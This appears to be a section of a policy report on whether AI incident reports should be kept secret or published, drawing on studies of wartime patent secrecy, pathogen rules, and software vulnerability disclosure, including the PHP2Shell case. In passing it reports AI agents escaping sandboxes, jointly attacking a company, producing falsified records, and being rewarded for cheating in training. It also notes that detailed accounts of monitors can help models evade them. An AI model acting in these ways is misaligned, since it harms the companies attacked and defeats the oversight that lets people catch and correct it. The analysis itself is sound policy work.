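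An AI counterpart to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would have to define an operator more broadly than the nuclear industry does. Nearly everyone who could explain a reactor fault worked for a utility, a manufacturer or the government, whereas much of the expertise on AI misbehaviour is in universities and small nonprofits. INPO can also find every operator easily because running a power reactor in the United States requires a licence, but there is no comparable list of the people who run AI agents in sandboxes.

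## What secrecy rules have measurably done to research

The histories of bombs and reactors don't show what the people working under secrecy would have done without it. Economists have tried to estimate the effect of restrictions by studying cases in which a government or company suddenly closed or opened access to one kind of research but left similar research alone. They compare how much each kind changed. Anything that affected both equally, such as a war or a surge in funding, cancels out, so the remaining difference is probably the effect of the change in access.

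Comparing restricted and unrestricted work directly would give the wrong answer about secrecy's effects, because officials tend to restrict important work. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied inventions that the US Patent Office ordered secret during the Second World War. Those patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year, more likely because officials had picked out influential inventions than because secrecy made them influential.

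### Secret patents in the Second World War

From July 1940, the Patent Office could order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. Examiners sent sensitive applications to staff from four agencies, and one recommendation for secrecy was enough for an order. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. At their peak, the orders covered more than half of the applications on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On November 30, 1945, the office cancelled nearly all of them at once.

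The mass cancellation makes it possible to measure the effect of secrecy, because an invention filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one filed in the spring of 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy did harm, it should have harmed the early filings more. Gross measured the gap between secret patents and other patents of the same type and year, and checked whether it changed as the war went on. Gross also looked at 13,131 patents that officials had considered making secret but did not. If those patents had followed the same pattern, something other than secrecy would have to explain it.

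They did not follow it, but the secret patents of firms without government research contracts did. Relative to comparable patents, the secret patents these firms filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citation than those they filed in 1940. Firms cited their own secret patents as usual, but other firms cited them less, as expected if outsiders did not know about the inventions. The gap was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross concludes that long secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that people did not permanently forget the ideas.

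Firms with a high share of secret patent applications in a field also became less likely to patent there again. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without a government customer. Some of these firms may have kept inventing in the field but stopped applying for patents, though Gross doubts it, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones.

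The effect on sales did not last as long. Gross searched five catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new terms from wartime patents. A typical catalogue contained about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The secrecy orders probably did keep inventions out of public view, which supports the case for secrecy. Gross reports that words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, such as "radar" and "fission", became no more common in books than other new technical words until 1945, when their use jumped. But word counts in books can't detect spying, and ordinary wartime classification also kept these subjects out of print.

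Firms that held contracts with the government's wartime research office showed no detectable loss of citations. They could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. This option plausibly explains the result, though the data do not confirm it, and it suggests that secrecy does less damage when insiders have a practical way to share information.

Patents did not list citations until February 1947, so the study's data miss inventions that followed quickly. Gross got similar results by tracking new words in patent titles, but fewer than 100 of those words came from secret patents. The study also cannot measure how much American invention lost as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the total loss may have been small.

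### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

American rules on dangerous germs restrict who may possess, use and ship them, but do not make the findings secret. Their effects therefore give some idea of how much security restrictions hinder research when scientists can still publish.

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Two laws, passed in 2001 and 2002, barred certain people from possessing the most dangerous germs and required laboratories to register those germs and submit staff for government checks. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, as a control. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for papers per million dollars of funding. The last column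 is calculated from those figures.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

*Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive to study, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. Relative to *Klebsiella* papers, anthrax papers became about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times.

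Some scientists explained the spending to Casman by saying that paperwork had doubled the time their work took and that they were paying for guards, cameras and walls, according to Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, recalled that her clearance for the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months before they could enter even the laboratory where they would train for it. The Army has additional rules of its own, so her experience may not be typical.

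Morse thinks the study cannot attribute the rise in costs to the regulations alone. Laboratory animals had become more expensive, universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, and the researchers did not examine what kind of work each grant paid for. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules in the 1990s and so is not neutral, but the objection is sound. A sudden, large increase in funding would also lower the number of papers per dollar for a while, because new laboratories and newly trained staff take years to produce results.

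The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly. New scientists entered the field, though many soon left. More institutions took part, and military laboratories collaborated more with others. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. This growth supports the argument that security status brings money and attention, and much of the money reached research. But the attacks prompted both the spending and the restrictions, so Congress could presumably have paid for the research under lighter rules.

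The rules may also have made laboratories safer, which a count of papers would not show. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of possible thefts, losses or releases of regulated germs and toxins. Of these, 88 concerned losses, 639 concerned releases and none concerned thefts. Investigators confirmed only one loss, a fungus that went missing among 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. Without a similar count from before the laws, nobody can tell how many thefts the rules prevented, but the release reports did at least alert the government to many possible accidents.

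### How the First World War divided science

Anthrax researchers could still read each other's papers, but many scientists lost easy access to the best work in their field when the First World War began in 1914. Journals from enemy countries arrived late, organizers cancelled conferences or limited them to one side, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues.

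*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) follows 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. After World War I began, the share of their citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the newer papers, rather than that they had refused to cite them.

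To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on enemy research with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from what became the enemy side, mostly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Access to the best work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%.

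War disrupts research in many ways besides delaying the post, but the results held when the researchers allowed for deaths and fighting in each country, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. Scientists who had relied on research from friendly countries also seem to have published less, with a decline about half as large. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and for the top 1% of research it is not clearly distinguishable from the larger decline either. Some of the damage may therefore have come from wartime disruption to foreign contact in general.

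A rule on AI incidents is unlikely to cut researchers off from an entire country's science, so a one-third drop is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

### Engineered mice

In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Researchers needed costly licences and had to report to the company every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency. After that, researchers only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Mice made with the more common "knock-out" method did not become easier to get.

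Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that first described it, so citations roughly measure how often they use it. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared 130 papers describing DuPont's Cre-lox and Onco mice with 2,041 papers on other mice. After the agreements, the papers on DuPont's mice received about 30% more citations a year than predicted from the comparison. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% later.

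Newcomers accounted for most of the increase in citations. Citations by senior scientists who had never previously cited a particular mouse rose by 38%. Citations by those who had rose by 13%, which could be due to chance. The newer papers also contained more keywords that nobody had previously linked to that mouse, which suggests that researchers were trying new questions.

DuPont restricted access to the mice without imposing secrecy. Until the agreements, many scientists could not easily get the mice, although anyone could read the papers describing them. The same distinction matters for AI, because a researcher testing an explanation of the July attack on Hugging Face would want the transcripts and, ideally, the model, as well as the public accounts.

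The mouse study is also limited because only 28 of the mice were Cre-lox. The agreements removed fees, paperwork and legal claims together, so nobody can tell which of these had kept researchers away. Citations also don't measure the quality of the work done with the mice.

### From papers and patents to AI incidents

Research continued in all of these cases, so they give little support to the fear that restrictions would destroy AI safety as a field. The damage was partial, and in two cases it fell mainly on outsiders, such as small firms without government contracts and scientists who had never worked with a particular mouse. Many AI safety researchers are similarly outsiders, so a policy could considerably harm their research while barely affecting research at the large developers.

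The size of the harm is much harder to apply to AI safety, because papers and patents are poor measures of safety. A rule that stops a reckless experiment may prevent an accident even though it reduces the number of papers. A researcher can publish ten papers on sandbox escapes without any developer changing a sandbox. Counts of papers and patents also leave out some of the most useful communication. A study of citations would probably have missed the search that Anthropic began after OpenAI's July announcement.

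Citation studies provide some evidence about whether people can explain a failure and share the explanation, but almost none about whether anyone detects the next failure or changes practice because of the last one. A government could point to a growing number of papers on AI incidents while the incidents became more frequent, or restrict publication and see fewer of both.

Incident records also differ from most of the restricted material in these studies because outsiders have no good substitute for them. An inventor who could not read a secret radar patent might work out something similar, and a geneticist who could not afford one mouse could often use another. Models that anyone can download only partly replace a developer's logs, because they may not be capable enough to fail in the worst ways. Secrecy could therefore have a larger effect on research into those failures than any effect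 Gross or Murray and colleagues measured.

The speed of AI development also makes the comparison less favorable to secrecy. For patents filed in 1940 and 1941, a wartime secrecy order delayed grant and publication by about two and a half years on average. A delay that long would span several generations of AI models. Even a few months might matter in AI, whereas a delay of a few months in 1945 had no measurable effect on when inventors got their patents.

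In AI, the August inquiry at OpenAI comes closest to measuring how much access helps, because the investigators discovered the falsified records only after OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. This is a single case without a comparison group, and the investigators had also had more time by then. But it measures whether the people explaining a failure got it right, which citation counts cannot do.

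## Whether publishing a failure helps attackers or defenders more

Counts of papers and patents leave out the harm that supporters of secrecy fear most, that somebody will read about a failure and copy it. Nobody has measured how often this happens with AI incident reports, because so few detailed ones exist. But computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws, and have collected some data.

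### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics answered with arguments from computer security: attackers would build their own models anyway, and defenders needed something to study. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that these arguments apply to every field. In their framework, the answer depends mainly on three questions:

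1. Could attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other? If so, publishing it does little extra harm.
2. Who can use it? Publication helps people most if they have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Working code extends the zone to people with very little skill. The same test applies to defenders, who may already know what a paper would tell them.
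3. Does a good fix exist, and how quickly can it spread?

Shevlane and Dafoe say that researchers considering a risky publication should ask what they would want the whole field to do. They reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing.

The case for publishing is strong for software flaws, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. The case is weaker for door locks. When Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings in 2003, locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. The case is weakest for nuclear engineering, because centrifuge blueprints do not help defenders build better bunkers.

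Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases in AI. AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. But they were thinking of research that gives people new abilities. An incident report describes a fault in a sandbox, a model or a company, and developers can change all three. In an appendix on accidents, they similarly argue that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, its developers can remove the defect. Their framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as holding a company to account, so a report that slightly helps attackers on balance might still be worth publishing.

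### What happens after someone discloses a software flaw

Disclosure makes vendors release patches faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT, which coordinates reports of flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. It estimated that the probability of a vendor releasing a patch at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times once the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws. The public flaws may have differed from the secret ones in ways the records don't show, but the effect is large, and vendors have an obvious reason to hurry when their customers can read about the problem.

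Disclosure also brings more attacks. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched data that the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. They looked for malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws and had appeared on a computer before the flaw was disclosed. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in secret, for an average of 312 days and usually against few targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

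That range counts attacks, not damage, so it is a weaker argument for secrecy than it looks. Once a flaw is public, antivirus software can usually recognize attacks that use it, whereas the earlier victims had almost no defence. Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws, so the study cannot show what disclosure does when no attacker has found the flaw. The results do fit the idea of a Goldilocks zone, since a few skilled attackers used each flaw quietly for months and many less skilled ones joined in after disclosure.

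It is harder to measure whether attackers would have found a flaw anyway. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes RAND research on more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret. The researchers estimated that other people discovered only about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. At that rate, a flaw could stay secret for a long time.

A patch protects only those who install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis in which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them for about nine of the 15 months covered. So disclosure works best when the fix is ready first and users install it quickly, which is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure.

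### The PHP flaws of October 2026

All of those studies predate AI systems that can find flaws and write attacks. A serious memory flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites, provides a recent test. A developer noticed the first signs of it in 2024, but nobody could show how an attacker would use it. Every possible repair had drawbacks, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

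On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a way to take over a server through the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and another company, Wiz, reported a further line of attack on August 24. According to Pearlman's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Calif had worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the first two discoveries may have depended on similar tools. Attackers can use similar tools too, so RAND's low rate of rediscovery is probably out of date.

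The finders and the PHP developers then kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while they changed roughly 200 files. The secret leaked two days before the planned release. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on October 20, with an exaggerated severity score but no technical details. Five hours later, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The developers moved the release forward by a day, to October 21, although the distributors who deliver PHP to users were still preparing their packages. One distributor, Chainguard, released the fix before the agreed time. Its chief executive pointed to reports that attacks had already begun, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up.

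Some evidence suggests that attackers were active before the patch. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, before the leak. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the company's decoy servers received their first suspicious request about two hours after Calif's video and 16 hours before the patch. Mass activity started shortly after the patches came out, much as Bilge and Dumitras would have predicted.

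One researcher had warned that AI might let attackers exploit the PHP2Shell flaws "instantly, on a large scale" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*). By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Attackers got into a researcher's decoy servers on October 24. The security company Dream claimed that a separate chain of attacks had taken over 25 real servers (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). Another company, Palo Alto Networks, withdrew its claim that the flaws explained a break-in at a European government agency. As of October 27, the feared mass exploitation had apparently not happened, though one expert expected small businesses, which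 patch slowly, to suffer most (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

The leak still did damage. Governments and banks took websites offline as a precaution, and on the first day they had to make that decision using a wrong severity score and without an official explanation. The fix was also incomplete, and the developers had to repair part of it on November 19, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

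Secrecy was useful during the ten weeks when people were writing a fix, but not during the two years before that, because nobody outside a small team knew enough to complain. A private demonstration of a working attack ended the delay, so people can be made to hurry without publicity. The case also suggests that attackers with AI do not automatically get ahead of defenders, although this flaw was unusually hard to exploit and some victims may not have noticed a break-in.

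### Four parts of an incident report

The case for secrecy differs for each kind of information in an AI incident report. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a report on the Hugging Face attack should answer, and few of the answers would help an attacker. The questions include what incentives the models had, how the company detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

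| Part of the report | Who gains from publication | Who could misuse it | Delay that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical details of the flaws the model exploited | Everyone who runs the same software | Attackers, even unskilled ones if the report includes working code | Until users have had time to install a fix, often weeks or a few months |
| The model's behaviour and reasoning | Safety researchers, and developers who monitor similar models | People who want to get past a monitor | A few weeks, to take out commands, private data and details of the monitors |
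| Causes in training | Everyone who trains models | Rival developers, and users of a released model with the same tendency | None for the general cause, unless a released model needs new safeguards first |
| Mistakes by staff and managers | Other developers, regulators and the public | Almost nobody, once the company has closed the gap | Days or weeks |

The technical details most resemble an ordinary software flaw, which coordinated disclosure already handles. Working attack code can stay private even after the patch, perhaps permanently, because defenders can usually test their systems without it. When a fix takes years to spread, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026, publication may have to wait much longer. But some containment failures involve no flaw in anyone else's software. If a developer left internet access on by mistake, other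 developers can check their own settings the same day because there is no patch to wait for.

An attacker usually has less to copy from a record of the model's behaviour and reasoning. Knowing that hundreds of agents agreed to attack a company does not give anyone hundreds of capable agents. The main danger is that people can turn defensive knowledge to offensive use, which Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability. They note that developers can train an AI system against a detector until the detector misses it. An exact description of how a monitor works therefore deserves more protection than a transcript of what the monitor caught. Researchers lose a great deal when transcripts are heavily edited, because they may disagree about the model's motive and need the original words to settle the question.

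Knowing what in training caused a failure is useful mostly to people who train large models. OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, for example, gives other developers a reason to check their own records for the same problem. A malicious developer could use such a finding to produce a badly behaved model on purpose, but anyone able to train such a model could probably work out how without it. A more realistic worry is that a full account of a training run might help commercial rivals build a stronger model, but the developer can publish the cause without the other details of the run. If customers are already using a model with the same tendency, the developer should add safeguards before publishing how to trigger the behavior, but it need not wait until it has trained a replacement.

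The security argument for secrecy is weakest for mistakes by staff and managers. If nobody reads alerts at weekends, an attacker could exploit that, but only until somebody starts reading them. After that, the information is useful mainly to other companies that might make the same mistake. But the company has strong reasons to keep it quiet. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) found that vendors' share prices tended to fall when somebody announced a flaw in their products, and a story about careless managers could be more damaging. Officials should therefore be suspicious when a developer cites national security as its reason for withholding this part of an incident report. The report can omit the names of junior staff without losing anything that another company needs.

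### An invented example

A small calculation shows how these considerations trade off. All the numbers are invented.

In a hypothetical case, five developers use the same faulty type of sandbox, and a model has just escaped from a sandbox of this type elsewhere. If nobody publishes the cause, each of the five has a 20% chance of a similar escape within a year, and each escape does 10 units of harm. If somebody publishes it, each developer's chance falls to 8%. There is also a 5% chance that an attacker will use the fault to do 40 units of harm, and immediate publication raises that chance to 15%.

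On average, publication prevents 5 × 0.12 × 10 = 6 units of harm from escapes and adds 0.10 × 40 = 4 units from misuse, so publishing wins by 2 units. In general, publishing wins when

*n* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *M*

Here *n* is the number of developers with the fault. Each has a chance *p*₀ of repeating the failure under secrecy and *p*₁ after publication, and each repeat does harm *H*. The chance of misuse is *q*₀ under secrecy and *q*₁ after publication, and misuse would do harm *M*. With these numbers, publishing is better if at least four developers have the fault, and secrecy is better if fewer do. If attackers would probably have found the fault anyway, *q*₁ is close to *q*₀ and publishing adds little risk of misuse. If developers cannot fix the fault even after learning of it, *p*₁ is close to *p*₀ and publishing prevents few repeats.

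Suppose the publisher waits 13 weeks, a quarter of the year, while users install a fix. The five developers go without the information for that quarter, so publication prevents only 4.5 units of harm. But with the fix in place, publication raises the chance of misuse by only 2 percentage points, which adds 0.8 units of harm, so waiting improves the overall result. Each week of delay reduces protection by about 0.12 units, so further delay makes sense only while it lowers the expected harm from misuse by more than that.

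A partial release can do even better. Suppose an explanation without the technical details gives developers three quarters of the protection and raises the chance of misuse by 1 percentage point. The publisher can release that explanation immediately and add the details after 13 weeks.

| Choice | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish everything at once | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
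| Publish everything after 13 weeks | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Publish only the explanation, at once | 4.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Publish the explanation at once and the details after 13 weeks | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

The staged release is also less sensitive to a bad estimate of *M*. Publishing everything at once is worse than silence if misuse would do more than 60 units of harm, six times as much as an escape. The staged release is worse than silence only above about 280 units. Someone who expects misuse to be catastrophic could still prefer secrecy, though repeated escapes might be catastrophic too.

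Someone who favors secrecy could warn the five developers privately instead of staying silent. If nobody leaks the warning, it prevents all 6 units and adds none, so it beats every choice in the table. But suppose three universities use the same type of sandbox, with the same risks, and nobody thinks to warn them. A private warning, like the secret knowledge that strengthened DES, protects only the people who receive it. It still prevents only 6 units, while the staged release now has a net benefit of 8.2. Warning the five privately and then making the staged release yields about 8.6.
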